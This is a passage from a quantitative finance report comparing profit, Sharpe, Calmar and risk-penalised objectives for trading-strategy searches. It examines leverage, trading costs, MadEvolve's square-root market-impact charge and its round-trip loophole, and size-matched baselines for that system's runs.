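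A later experiment on real prices closely matches the leverage argument. In *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019) trained networks to trade 88 futures contracts, including commodities, bonds and currencies. Each day, a network chose a position between −1 and 1 for each contract, and they adjusted that position for the contract's recent volatility. They trained each type of network once to maximise average return and once to maximise the Sharpe ratio. They tested the networks from 1995 to 2015, retraining them every five years on data up to that point.

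The table gives yearly returns before trading costs, first as the networks produced them and then after the researchers scaled every portfolio to about 15% volatility. The LSTM is a type of network that retains information from earlier inputs.

| Network | Unscaled, trained on return | Unscaled, trained on Sharpe | Scaled, trained on return | Scaled, trained on Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 4.7% | 4.1% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
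| Two-layer network | 6.4% | 4.4% | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| WaveNet | 3.2% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| LSTM | 5.4% | 4.5% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Training on return gave the higher unscaled return in all four cases, but training on the Sharpe ratio gave the higher return at equal volatility. The difference is largest for the LSTM. Its Sharpe-trained version had an unscaled volatility of 1.6%, against 4.6% for the return-trained version, so it could take on far more leverage. Its worst drawdown after scaling was also smaller, at 21% compared with 37%.

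The return-trained LSTM probably held nearly full positions most of the time. Without costs, the largest allowed position in the direction of the forecast always maximises expected return, even if the forecast is weak. Consistent with this explanation, a simple rule that always takes a full position in the direction of the past year's price change had the same unscaled return (5.4%) and volatility (4.6%) as the LSTM.

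Leverage alone doesn't explain every row. Before scaling, the return-trained two-layer network had the higher Sharpe ratio, 1.49 against 1.38, and multiplying positions by a constant can't reverse that order. The scaling itself changed the Sharpe ratios, presumably because it reduced positions in turbulent periods, and this helped the Sharpe-trained version more. The figures also exclude fees, interest and market impact, so larger positions add no costs. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) also assumes zero market impact. Experiments with these assumptions can't test the conditions under which leverage fails.

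Genetic programming, which evolves trading rules by recombining parts of them, provides weaker evidence. In *Evolving Trading Strategies With Genetic Programming*, the practitioner Kostadinov warns beginners against maximising total return alone. In a rising market, he writes, the winner is often a "lazy" strategy that buys at the start, holds to the end and comes out ahead by avoiding trading costs. Total return also ignores the volatility of holding throughout.

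Adjusting for risk can reveal an advantage that raw returns hide, but only if the trading rules have one. An earlier study evolved rules for the S&P 500 and found no evidence that they earned more than holding the index. Neely (1999) revisited that study in *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets*. After he adjusted for risk, the rules compared better with holding the index but still did not significantly outperform it.

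### Sharpe before costs and Sharpe after costs

Lim and colleagues' LSTM also shows how a Sharpe objective can lead to far too much trading. When they charged ten basis points (0.1%) on each trade, the Sharpe-trained version went from earning 45.1% a year to losing 83.3%. That drop implies the scaled portfolio traded nearly 1,300 times the account's value each year, or about five times its value every trading day. A cost of 3.5 basis points per trade would therefore eliminate the profit.

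The amount of trading a Sharpe objective encourages depends on whether the score includes costs, which is why this seems to contradict the complaint that it leads to too little trading. Before costs, a small change of position is worth making whenever it improves the forecast return or reduces volatility even slightly, because the change is free. After costs, each trade has to earn enough to cover its own costs and justify the volatility it adds.

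The threshold model can produce both errors at once if the cost of each traded day rises from $5 to $10.

| Objective | Days traded | Yearly profit after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio before costs | 54% | $300 |
| Profit after costs | 32% | $420 |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 15% | $330 |

When a trade costs $10, a Sharpe ratio calculated without costs keeps every trade with an expected gain above $6.10, including many that lose money after costs. A Sharpe ratio calculated with costs is too strict, as it was at $5. At $5, the ratio without costs was also slightly too strict, so whether it leads to too much trading or too little depends on the cost of a trade.

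Lim and colleagues reduced the overtrading by including costs in the training score. They subtracted ten basis points times each change of position from the returns, then maximised the Sharpe ratio of what was left. The retrained LSTM earned 14.1% a year after costs, which was 97 percentage points more than before but only slightly more than the 13.3% from the simple rule based on the past year's price change. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained network passed up profitable trades, because the researchers didn't train a network on profit after costs for comparison.

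Saffell's single-asset traders, which learned from returns after costs, traded less often as costs rose from 0.2% to 1%. They kept a positive Sharpe ratio in all 100 trials.

Leaving out trading costs can matter more than the choice of objective. Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, trained trading programs on cryptocurrencies, Apple stock and two investments that track stock indexes. They used four rewards, including the latest return and the Sharpe ratio, and assumed no trading costs. When they added fees, every program's performance fell to zero. Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, complain that researchers define trading costs differently or omit them. A paper that reports a high Sharpe ratio without stating what trading costs it included therefore gives little reason to prefer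 the Sharpe ratio as an objective.

### Is extra size nearly free?

The owner of a search can answer this question by running the simulator twice, first with the higher-Sharpe strategy at its present size, then with its positions multiplied by the factor that should bring its volatility up to its rival's. Both runs need to include fees, interest, position limits and estimated market impact. Without them, the simulator will always show that positions can be scaled up without limit or extra cost.

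If profit grows by nearly the same factor as the positions, extra size is nearly free. Otherwise, the owner can work out how much of the expected profit survived:

share kept = profit at the larger size ÷ (factor × profit at the present size)

The strategy with the higher ratio still earns more than its rival if:

share kept > rival's Sharpe ratio ÷ its own Sharpe ratio

For the busy and selective strategies, the right-hand side is 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. If the selective strategy borrows at three points above the risk-free rate, it keeps 85% of its expected $30,000 and still has a higher expected profit than the busy one, but with the market impact described above it keeps only 62.5% and falls behind. If a position limit stops it from reaching the busy strategy's volatility, it may earn less but also risk less, and the owner has to decide whether higher profit or lower risk matters more.

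MadEvolve's Bitcoin baseline would probably fail this test, because it made only about 1.6 cents per $100 traded in 2024. If its owner doubled every order and the larger orders added 0.8 cents of impact per $100, total profit would not grow. The strategy's position cap would also block some of the increase. The owner of a strategy like this can't rely on leverage to recover the profit that a Sharpe objective gives up, which supports Kvasiuk and colleagues' decision to rank by profit after impact.

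A strategy that holds heavily traded futures for weeks at a time is much more likely to pass, at least in a small account. The same strategy could pass with $100,000 and fail with $1 billion, so the owner should run the test at the size they intend to trade.

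## Building a profit objective that charges for trading

If the simulator doesn't charge for market impact, a profitable strategy's simulated profit keeps growing with its order size, so a search that ranks strategies by raw profit has no best size to find. Kvasiuk and colleagues warn that an algorithm tuned on a backtest that omits this charge will systematically take positions that are too large.

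Fees grow in proportion to trade size, so subtracting them affects which trades are worth making but doesn't limit how large those trades should be. An impact charge does limit their size, because it grows faster than trade size.

In 2024, MadEvolve's baseline made about $174,000 before costs. Fees of $75,000 and estimated impact of $16,000 reduced this to $83,000, which was the search's starting point.

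### MadEvolve's impact charge

After each backtest, MadEvolve's impact model estimates how far the strategy's own trading has moved the price and charges each completed trade for dealing at the moved price.

It starts with a size effect s for each trade. Let Q be the trade's value in dollars, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and let V be the market's daily volume, which the model sets at $2 billion:

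s = √(|Q| ÷ V), with a minus sign for sales

Because of the square root, a trade four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The model then adds up the effects of all trades so far:

displacement = 0.005 × (sum of s) + 0.010 × (sum of s × G)

G = √(300 ÷ (300 + seconds since the trade))

The first part is permanent, so a purchase keeps the price up until sales offset it. The second part fades, quickly at first and then slowly. Half of it remains after 15 minutes, 28% after an hour and 6% after a day. Finally:

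cost of a trade = displacement × Q

Each trade counts towards its own displacement, with G equal to 1. If nobody has traded before, a $10,000 purchase raises the price by 0.0034% and costs 34 cents in impact and $1.50 in fees. A $100,000 purchase, the largest order the simulator allows, costs $10.61 in impact and $15 in fees. The impact cost is therefore 32 times as high for an order ten times as large, while the fee rises in proportion to the order.

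The cost of a trade also depends on earlier trades. A second $10,000 purchase 15 minutes after the first costs 56 cents, because the price is still higher from the first. A $10,000 sale at that moment would cost only 11 cents.

Kvasiuk and colleagues fitted the model to Bitcoin perpetuals (futures with no expiry date) on the exchange Hyperliquid. To be cautious, they charge each order for the full price displacement that remains once it is complete, although an order that fills gradually would pay less on average. They put that average at about half the final displacement, but it is two thirds if the price follows a square-root path.

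### The most profitable size

Suppose the owner multiplies every trade by k. Each size effect grows by √k, and so does the displacement. The cost is displacement times trade size, so it grows by √k × k, or k^1.5. If F is the profit after fees but before impact, and I is the impact cost at the original size:

PnL(k) = kF − k^1.5 × I

The derivative is F − 1.5 × √k × I. Setting it to zero gives the most profitable size:

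k* = (2F ÷ 3I)²

At that size, √k* × I equals two thirds of F, so impact costs take up two thirds of the profit before impact and the owner keeps one third. Volatility still grows in proportion to k. If impact costs are steady from day to day and the risk-free rate is zero, the Sharpe ratio is therefore a third of what it would be without impact.

For the baseline in 2024, F is about $98,700 and I about $16,100, which makes k* about 17. The table ignores the position cap.

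| Size k | Profit before impact | Impact cost | PnL | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,000 | $16,000 | $83,000 | 4.8 |
| 4 | $395,000 | $129,000 | $266,000 | 3.9 |
| 8 | $789,000 | $363,000 | $426,000 | 3.1 |
| 17 | $1,678,000 | $1,126,000 | $552,000 | 1.9 |
| 30 | $2,960,000 | $2,640,000 | $321,000 | 0.6 |

The profit curve is flat near the top, so going from 8 to 17 times the original size raises profit by 29% but more than doubles volatility. The strategy loses money beyond about 38 times the original size.

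At small multiples, by contrast, the charge hardly restrains the baseline. Doubling every trade would earn 92% of the profit it would earn if scaling were free. A modest increase in size is therefore nearly free in MadEvolve's own cost model, even though the baseline's margin is only 1.6 cents per $100. This weakens the case against using a Sharpe objective with leverage for this strategy. The main remaining argument against it is the position cap.

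The parameter search with Optuna gives some direct evidence that the researchers' hand-set limits held back size more than the impact charge did. The search could set the baseline's sizing factor anywhere from 500 to 50,000 and chose 49,816, up from a default of 10,000. It also raised the largest order to 49% of the position cap, just under the allowed maximum of 50%.

### Does the charge replace risk aversion?

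Kvasiuk and colleagues' second reason for choosing profit is that the charge for trading costs takes the place of risk aversion. This is partly right, because both limit how large a strategy's owner would make it.

But impact is a cost of trading, while most of the risk comes from holding a position. Suppose a strategy buys $200,000 of Bitcoin in two orders a minute apart and then holds it for a year. The purchase costs about $31 in impact and $30 in fees. If Bitcoin falls 3% in a day, the position loses $6,000. Those charges would be the same for an asset that never moved by more than 0.1%.

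Two strategies that send orders of the same size, at the same times and in the same direction pay the same impact costs. If both earn $100,000 a year, impact-adjusted PnL ranks them equally, even if one has an annual volatility of $20,000 and the other $200,000. If annual results are normally distributed, the second strategy would lose money in about three years out of ten, and the first almost never would.

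In MadEvolve, Kvasiuk and colleagues tuned the baseline's settings once with its original forecaster and once with the forecaster from Run 4. In the test period, the version with the Run 4 forecaster earned $160,000 and the other earned $103,000, so a ranking by profit puts the Run 4 version 55% ahead. But the Run 4 version's maximum drawdown was $88,000, compared with $17,000 for the other. Neither profit nor the Sharpe ratio, which was 4.15 for both, reflects this large difference in risk.

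### Charging for risk directly

An owner who dislikes volatility can subtract a charge for it:

variance-penalised profit = average profit − (λ ÷ 2) × variance of profit

The owner chooses λ, and a higher value expresses a stronger dislike of risk. The busy strategy from earlier earned $20,000 a year with a volatility of $20,000, and the selective one earned $12,000 with a volatility of $8,000. With λ at 0.00001 per dollar, the busy strategy scores $18,000 and the selective one $11,680. With λ ten times as high, the busy strategy scores zero and the selective one $8,800. The selective strategy scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.000048 per dollar.

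This penalty can also reject profitable trades, but the owner controls how many. In the threshold model with a $5 cost, each traded day adds a variance of 40,000 (the square of $200). At a λ of 0.0001, a trade is worth making if its expected profit after costs exceeds $2. That minimum is zero under a profit objective and was $5.20 under the Sharpe objective. The Sharpe minimum also depends on how good the strategy's other trades are, whereas the $2 minimum does not.

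If each strategy could be scaled freely to its best size under this penalty, its score would be its Sharpe ratio squared, divided by 2λ, and the ranking would be the same as by Sharpe ratio. With fees and market impact also subtracted, the score rewards a high Sharpe ratio only to the extent that the owner could scale the strategy up.

Another option is to maximise the account's growth, measured as the average of ln(1 + return). This is known as the Kelly criterion. For small returns it is close to a variance penalty with λ equal to one divided by the account's value, so the owner doesn't need to pick λ. It is much harsher than that penalty on large losses, and a loss of the whole account scores minus infinity.

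Suppose a strategy gains 1% on 99 days out of 100 and loses 70% on the other day. Its average return is 0.29% a day, so it scores well on a profit objective. The variance approximation still gives it a positive score, about 0.04% a day. But its average log return is −0.22% a day, so an owner who reinvested everything would typically lose more than 40% of the account in a year.

Log growth is still an aggressive goal. Without impact, it is highest when yearly volatility equals the Sharpe ratio, so a strategy with a ratio of 1.0 should run at a volatility of 100% of the account. For MadEvolve's baseline with a $200,000 account, maximising log growth under the variance approximation lowers the best size from 17 times to about 11.5 times, which cuts volatility by 31% and profit by only 8%. Yearly volatility would still be about as large as the account, and an owner who found that alarming would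 need a higher λ or a firm position limit. Neither penalty can account for losses of a kind absent from the backtest.

### How well the square-root law holds

MadEvolve's size effect comes from an empirical pattern, the square-root law:

price move = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Here Y is a constant near 1. The law describes metaorders, which are large orders that a trader splits into many small ones. There is good evidence for it from Bitcoin trading. In *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin*, Donier and Bonart (2014) used every trade on the MtGox exchange from August 2011 to November 2013. The data included an anonymous number for each trader, so Donier and Bonart could directly identify more than a million metaorders. They found an exponent of about 0.5 over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes, and a Y of about 0.9.

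MtGox was very different from a modern exchange, since it charged 0.6% per trade and had few professional arbitrageurs, but the law holds in modern markets too. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists earlier estimates of the exponent that cluster around 0.5, including 0.6 for 29,509 US stock metaorders from 2001 to 2003. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) finds the same law in about three million synthetic metaorders, made by assigning public trades in European index futures to imaginary traders.

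*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares over 178 trading days. The public data don't show who placed each order, so Vasaikar grouped runs of trades in the same direction into 1,012 likely metaorders. The best-fitting exponent relating price impact to order size was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66, which rules out a linear law. When he shuffled the buy and sell labels, the share of metaorders where the price moved in the direction of the trades fell from 86% to 51%, about what chance would give.

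An interval that wide makes k* very uncertain. If the exponent is δ, impact cost grows as k^(1+δ), and the best size is k* = (F ÷ ((1 + δ) × I))^(1÷δ). With the baseline's F and I, an exponent of 0.32 gives a best size of about 120 times the original, while 0.66 gives about 7 times and a linear law would give 3 times. Data from one stock can't settle the exponent, and the many other estimates near 0.5 make the extremes unlikely, but even a small error in the exponent can change k* enough to matter.

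MadEvolve's trades are also smaller than those for which the law is best established. *Co-impact* (2018), a study of institutional investors' orders, finds that the law works relatively well between about 0.1% and 10% of market volume. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that a straight line fits better below about 0.05%. The largest order in MadEvolve's simulator is 0.005% of the assumed daily volume, and even a full reversal from the maximum short position to the maximum long would be only 0.02%.

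The model also applies the law to each order separately, although *Market Impact* (2022), a review of the field, concludes that single orders follow no universal rule. More recent evidence is more favorable to this choice. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used Tokyo data that identify traders and found that the impact of a single order grows with the square root of its size, once the market has had enough time to absorb it, and then fades with the inverse square root of time. MadEvolve's fading part uses the same exponents.

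The permanent part has less support. Donier and Bonart found that metaorders unrelated to other traders' orders left almost no lasting impact. They also measured only orders that traded immediately, whereas MadEvolve's strategies post limit orders and wait for them to fill.

### When the charge is too low or too high

Suppose the real impact cost is c times what the simulator charges. The search picks the trade size with the highest simulated profit, and the owner then pays the real cost.

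| Real cost ÷ simulated cost | Chosen size ÷ truly best size | Profit as a share of the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | −400% |

These figures follow from the formula for PnL(k) and assume that nothing else limits size. Charging twice the real cost forfeits half the achievable profit, while charging half the real cost produces a loss four times the achievable profit. Overcharging is therefore sensible when the true cost is uncertain, as Kvasiuk and colleagues do.

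Such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. Vasaikar's fitted constant for Apple is 0.69, but he also reports a corrected value of 0.34, because grouping anonymous trades tends to inflate the constant about twofold. Impact also doubles if the real market trades $500 million a day instead of the assumed $2 billion.

MadEvolve's charge also leaves out volatility, which is part of the square-root law. The charge's two coefficients add up to 0.015. With Donier and Bonart's constant of 0.9, that matches the law for a single order on a day when volatility is about 1.7%. At 5% volatility, the charge would be only a third of what the law predicts. A search could therefore favour strategies that trade heavily in volatile markets, where the simulator undercharges most.

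A fixed cost per trade distorts a strategy differently, because it changes which trades the strategy makes. In the threshold model, the real cost was $5 per traded day and the best profit was $997 a year. If the simulator charges nothing, its most profitable strategy trades every day and earns $751 after real costs. If it charges $30, a trade pays off only when the signal exceeds 3, which happens less than once a year, and the strategy earns about $19.

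Searches can also end in inactivity when costs are not the obvious culprit. Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, trained programs to act as market makers, which continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell. The price of their single simulated stock moved at random with constant volatility. One program learned from profit alone. The other learned from a score with two risk charges:

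score = profit − shortfall of cash below a minimum − value of inventory above a maximum

Over 400 rounds of up to 200 steps each, the profit-only program had long stretches of zero reward. Nand and Guney think it had learned that most trades lose money and so set its buying and selling prices too far apart for anyone to trade with it. The program with the penalties quoted closer prices and earned more in total. Nand and Guney suggest that the penalties kept it from running out of cash or piling up stock it could not easily sell. A charge for risk can therefore lead to more trading, at least in one simple simulation.

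Suri, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *TradeR*, saw a program stop trading for another reason. They trained it on minute-by-minute prices of 35 US stocks from April 2019 to March 2020 and compared three rewards. When the reward was profit since the start of the round, the program often made an early gain and then did nothing, because another trade could reduce its reward and doing nothing left it unchanged. The profit or loss at each step was too noisy a reward to learn from. The program learned best when the reward was its current cash balance.

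Both programs learned from feedback during trading, whereas MadEvolve scores a finished backtest, so the mechanism in *TradeR* doesn't carry over directly, but the search could still settle on a strategy that never trades. If every small change to an idle strategy loses money in the simulator, the idle strategy will outscore them all. An owner can test for this by repeating the search with half the estimated trading cost and with twice the estimate. If the winning strategy trades in one case and not in the other, the result depends on the cost estimate, which needs better data.

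The winner of MadEvolve's Run 5 shows how far a strategy can adapt to a charge without going idle. Its code adds a buffer of 4.5 cents per $100, three times the exchange fee, to its estimate of fees before deciding whether to trade. The strategy still traded $7.3 billion in 2024.

### Round trips that earn money from the cost model

Under some cost models, a strategy can profit just by trading in a certain pattern, even if it cannot predict the price, and no choice of coefficients fixes this flaw.

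In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) study round trips, sequences of trades that end at the starting position. They call a round trip a price manipulation if it makes money on average through its own effect on prices. They prove that if permanent price impact doesn't change over time, it must be proportional to trade size. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited expected profits at an unlimited Sharpe ratio. Temporary impact can take more general forms.

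MadEvolve's permanent part grows with the square root of size, so it breaks this rule. Ten small purchases raise the price by ten steps, but one sale of the same total size lowers it by only √10, or about 3.2, steps. The sale therefore happens at a price that the purchases have raised by more than the sale lowers it. *No Arbitrage and Market Impact* (Gatheral, 2008) describes the same strategy of buying slowly in small pieces and selling fast.

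In an example using MadEvolve's model, a strategy buys $100,000 of Bitcoin in equal orders one minute apart, then sells everything in a single order a minute later. The market price does not change.

| Purchases | Impact charged on purchases | Impact credited on the sale | Net credit | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of $10,000 | $16.21 | $16.49 | $0.28 | $30 |
| 100 of $1,000 | $33.59 | $49.81 | $16.22 | $30 |
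| 1,000 of $100 | $75.07 | $130.56 | $55.49 | $30 |

With ten purchases, fees far exceed the credit. With about 300, which takes five hours, the two are equal. With 1,000, the strategy gains $25 without any forecast. That gain is tiny compared with the price risk of holding $100,000 of Bitcoin for 17 hours, but it is a steady bias, and a search could find it over a year of simulated trading. The baseline's default settings allow such small orders because they set no minimum trade size.

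Nearly all of the credit comes from the permanent part. For impact that fades as a power of time, Gatheral derives that the exponents for size and fading must add up to at least 1. MadEvolve's fading part just meets this condition, with both exponents at 0.5. However, it fades very little in the first minutes, unlike the pure power law in his derivation, and this leaves a small loophole. With the permanent part removed, the strategy with 100 purchases would still receive $2.26 and the one with 1,000 would receive $3.18, both well below the fees. Gatheral notes that costs such as the gap between buying and selling prices weaken these conditions in practice.

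MadEvolve's winners show no sign of exploiting the flaw on a large scale, since their reported impact costs stayed positive. The Run 5 winner paid 0.72 cents per $100 traded in 2024 and 0.71 cents in the test period, more than twice the baseline's rate. The best strategy from the Claude Code search paid $430,000 and $205,000 in the same two periods. A positive total could still include some credits, so the owner of a search should test the cost model before using it. A short program can do this by generating thousands of round trips at a constant market price, including some that make many small purchases and then one large sale. If any round trip makes money after fees, making the permanent part of the impact proportional to trade size, or dropping it, removes most of the incentive.

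## Checking whether a profit gain came only from larger positions

The final strategy from MadEvolve's Run 1 earned $533,000 on the 2024 validation data, 6.4 times as much as the baseline, but it also traded 6.6 times as much. Multiplying every baseline order by 6.6 could also have raised profit, so we can't tell from profit alone whether the search found a better strategy.

Five checks help to separate the two explanations:

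1. Divide the new strategy's traded volume by the original's. Call the result k.
2. Estimate what the original would have earned with every trade k times as large, after market impact. This is the size-matched baseline. Compare the new strategy's profit with it.
3. Compare the Sharpe ratios, after lowering the original's to allow for the extra impact it would have paid at k times its size.
4. Compare the Calmar ratios over the same dates.
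5. Read the new code to see what changed, then rerun it with any plain size multiplier set back to its old value.

Kvasiuk and colleagues do most of this. In the third check, though, they compare each new strategy's Sharpe ratio with that of the baseline at its original size, which understates the improvement.

### Why uniform scaling leaves both ratios unchanged

Let x be a strategy's profit on a given day, with average m and standard deviation s. If the trader multiplies every position by k and costs grow in proportion, each day's profit becomes kx and the average becomes km. Each day's distance from the average becomes k(x − m), so the standard deviation becomes ks. With a risk-free rate of zero, the daily Sharpe ratio is km ÷ ks, which equals m ÷ s, the same as before.

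Scaling every position by k also leaves the Calmar ratio unchanged. Let C be the cumulative profit on a given day and P its highest level so far, so that the drawdown is P − C. Scaling turns C into kC and P into kP, so every drawdown, including the largest, becomes k times as large. Annualised profit does too, so k cancels in the ratio. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014), in *Drawdown*, prove the scaling of drawdown for continuous time.

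Benhamou and Guez (2018) state in *Incremental Sharpe and other performance ratios* that leverage has no effect on a ratio if its numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the positions. This general rule covers the Sharpe ratio, the Calmar ratio and several related ratios, such as the Sortino ratio, which counts only downside volatility.

### When scaling does change them

Market impact breaks the proof because it grows faster than trade size. With F as profit before impact and I as the impact cost at the original size, the size-matched baseline earns kF − k^1.5 × I, the formula used earlier to find the most profitable size. Dividing this by k times the original volatility gives:

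size-matched Sharpe ratio = original Sharpe ratio × (F − √k × I) ÷ (F − I)

This assumes that impact costs are steady from day to day. For MadEvolve's baseline in 2024, multiplying every trade by 6.6 would lower the ratio from 4.81 to about 3.3.

Market impact can even reverse a ranking by Sharpe ratio. *Equity Factors* (Benaych-Georges, Bouchaud and Ciliberti, 2020) compares two ways of betting on traits that predict stock returns, such as momentum. One portfolio bought favoured stocks and sold unfavoured ones short, while the other only bought stocks and hedged with index futures. With $1 billion and all costs included, the first had a Sharpe ratio of about 1 and the second 0.56. But the first traded much more, and the paper concludes that at a large enough size, impact costs would make it the worse of the two.

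In thinly traded assets, the reversal can come at a much smaller portfolio size. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) tests a system that adds less liquid assets to a recommended list. With a €100,000 portfolio, the expanded list had a Sharpe ratio of 1.64 after costs, against 1.56 for the original. At €300,000, its ratio was slightly lower than the original's. These thresholds are based on trading volumes at a single broker, so the true ones are probably higher. By contrast, *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) estimates that market impact lowers the Sharpe ratio of the whole trend-following industry by only about 0.1, with the industry's trades making up about 1% of market volume.

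Position caps also break the proof, because they stop the trader from scaling every position by the same factor. By default, MadEvolve's baseline reaches its $200,000 cap only if the forecast exceeds the fee threshold by 20 times the typical forecast size σ (ignoring the code's other corrections). If its positions were 6.6 times larger, it would reach the cap at 3σ above the threshold, and if they were 17 times larger, at 1.2σ. Once the cap limits some positions, they are no longer all proportional to the original ones, and the ratios can rise or fall.

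Subtracting a fixed risk-free rate can make larger positions look like a better strategy. The made-up account from the start, with an average return of 1% a month, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.96 when the risk-free rate is 0.2% a month. If its owner doubles every position without needing to borrow, the ratio rises to 1.08, because the same 0.2% is subtracted from a return twice as large.

When profits compound, changing position size can change the Calmar ratio. Suppose a strategy reinvests its profits and returns +30%, −20% and +30% over three periods that make up a year. It gains 35.2% with a drawdown of 20%, for a Calmar ratio of 1.76. At double the size, it gains 53.6% with a drawdown of 40%, and the ratio falls to 1.34. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of gold futures, models compounding together with market impact. In its model, the gain in growth is proportional to position size, the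 loss to volatility grows with the square of size, and impact grows with its 1.5th power. MadEvolve measures profits and drawdowns in dollars without reinvestment, so compounding does not affect them.

The length of the record matters for drawdown too, since a longer record has more chances to contain a bad stretch. Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, derive how fast the expected drawdown grows if profits follow a random walk with a steady upward trend. In terms of yearly volatility σ, yearly Sharpe ratio S (with no risk-free rate) and length T in years, their result for long records is:

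expected maximum drawdown ≈ (σ ÷ 2S) × (ln(2S²T) + 0.577)

For an asset similar to the S&P 500, they find a 90% chance that the maximum drawdown stays below 52% over ten years, and the same chance that it stays below 71% over a hundred years. CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013) therefore advises comparing Calmar ratios only over the same period. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya's *Maximum Drawdown* (2004) proposes scaling laws for records of different lengths. MadEvolve's validation period lasts 366 days and its test period 283, so a fair comparison measures each new strategy against the baseline within the same period.

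The two records also need the same sampling interval. Goldberg and Mahmoud point out that daily data don't show a flash crash that reverses within the day.

### MadEvolve's runs against the size-matched baseline

The volume ratios, profits and Sharpe ratios in the next table come from Kvasiuk and colleagues. The size-matched columns are new calculations based on their impact formula and printed totals.

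**Validation period (2024)**

| Strategy | Volume ratio k | PnL | Size-matched PnL | PnL ÷ size-matched PnL | Sharpe ratio | Size-matched Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | $83,000 | – | – | 4.81 | – |
| Run 1 | 6.6 | $533,000 | $381,000 | 1.4 | 4.83 | 3.3 |
| Run 2 | 20.5 | $2,238,000 | $532,000 | 4.2 | 6.49 | 1.5 |
| Run 3 | 8.9 | $973,000 | $451,000 | 2.2 | 6.51 | 3.0 |
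| Run 5 | 14.6 | $1,855,000 | $544,000 | 3.4 | 8.85 | 2.2 |

Run 4 is missing because it scored forecasts rather than profit. Kvasiuk and colleagues give a range of 1.4 to 4.1 for the profit ratio. The 4.2 for Run 2 is slightly above that range, probably because they print the baseline's impact rate to only two digits.

The paper gives test-period volumes only for the baseline and Run 5, so the other rows below assume the same volume ratios as in 2024. That is probably close, since Run 5's ratio barely changed between the periods.

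**Test period (January to October 2025)**

| Strategy | Volume ratio k | PnL | Size-matched PnL | PnL ÷ size-matched PnL | Sharpe ratio | Size-matched Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | $47,000 | – | – | 3.82 | – |
| Run 1 | 6.6 (assumed) | $271,000 | $233,000 | 1.2 | 4.45 | 2.9 |
| Run 2 | 20.5 (assumed) | $1,205,000 | $421,000 | 2.9 | 5.12 | 1.7 |
| Run 3 | 8.9 (assumed) | $473,000 | $284,000 | 1.7 | 5.11 | 2.6 |
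| Run 5 | 15.0 | $724,000 | $381,000 | 1.9 | 5.65 | 2.1 |

These profit ratios match the published range of 1.2 to 2.9. All four runs beat the size-matched baseline in both periods, so larger trades alone don't explain the gains under MadEvolve's cost model.

Larger positions explain a large part of some of the profit gains. In the test period, Run 1 earned $224,000 more than the baseline, and scaling alone would have provided about $186,000 of that, or 83%. Scaling would have provided less than a third of Run 2's gain.

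Run 1's validation Sharpe ratio is 4.83, almost identical to the baseline's 4.81, and Kvasiuk and colleagues conclude that the 2024 gain was "mostly sizing" while the test gain was genuine. But a baseline trading 6.6 times as much would have had a ratio of only about 3.3, so Run 1 had to make up for the extra impact to keep its ratio at 4.83. Its profit was 40% above the size-matched figure in 2024 but only about 16% above it in the test period, which is the opposite of their conclusion. The test period is also so short that chance alone could explain the increase in the Sharpe ratio from 3.82 to 4.45.

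The baseline strategy, which no search had modified, kept only 57% of its validation profit in the test period, partly because the test period is shorter. Runs 1 to 3 kept slightly less than the baseline, at 49% to 54%, and Run 5 kept considerably less, at 39%.

The share of winning days or trades is another quick check, because changing position sizes has little effect on it. In the test period, the win rate was 60.1% for the baseline, 55.1% for Run 1, 61.1% for Run 2, 53.0% for Run 3 and 49.8% for Run 5. Run 5 must therefore trade differently from the baseline, although a lower win rate is no evidence that it trades better.

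Part of Run 5's advantage depends directly on the impact model. In the test period, Run 5's impact cost was 0.71 cents per $100 traded, while the scaled baseline's would have been about 1.20 cents. This difference accounts for roughly half of Run 5's $343,000 lead over the size-matched figure. The rest came from higher profit before impact, which was 2.7 cents per $100 traded for Run 5 and 2.3 cents for the baseline.

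That saving may be a real improvement, such as better timing of orders. But the size-matched formula counts all additional volume as larger trades, and a strategy can also add volume by trading more often. In MadEvolve's model, many moderate purchases and sales that are spread over the day and offset one another can cost less than a few very large orders. An error in the impact model could therefore change the comparison considerably.

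### The Calmar figures don't match

Dividing each strategy's test profit by its maximum drawdown is enough to compare Calmar ratios within the test period, because annualising would multiply every ratio by the same number. The profit-to-drawdown ratios and recomputed multiples below were calculated for this report from published totals.

| Strategy | PnL | Maximum drawdown | PnL ÷ drawdown | Multiple of baseline, recomputed | Multiple of baseline, published |
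|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $46,800 | $8,200 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Run 1 | $271,000 | $22,500 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Run 2 | $1,205,000 | $99,000 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Run 5 | $724,200 | $70,100 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

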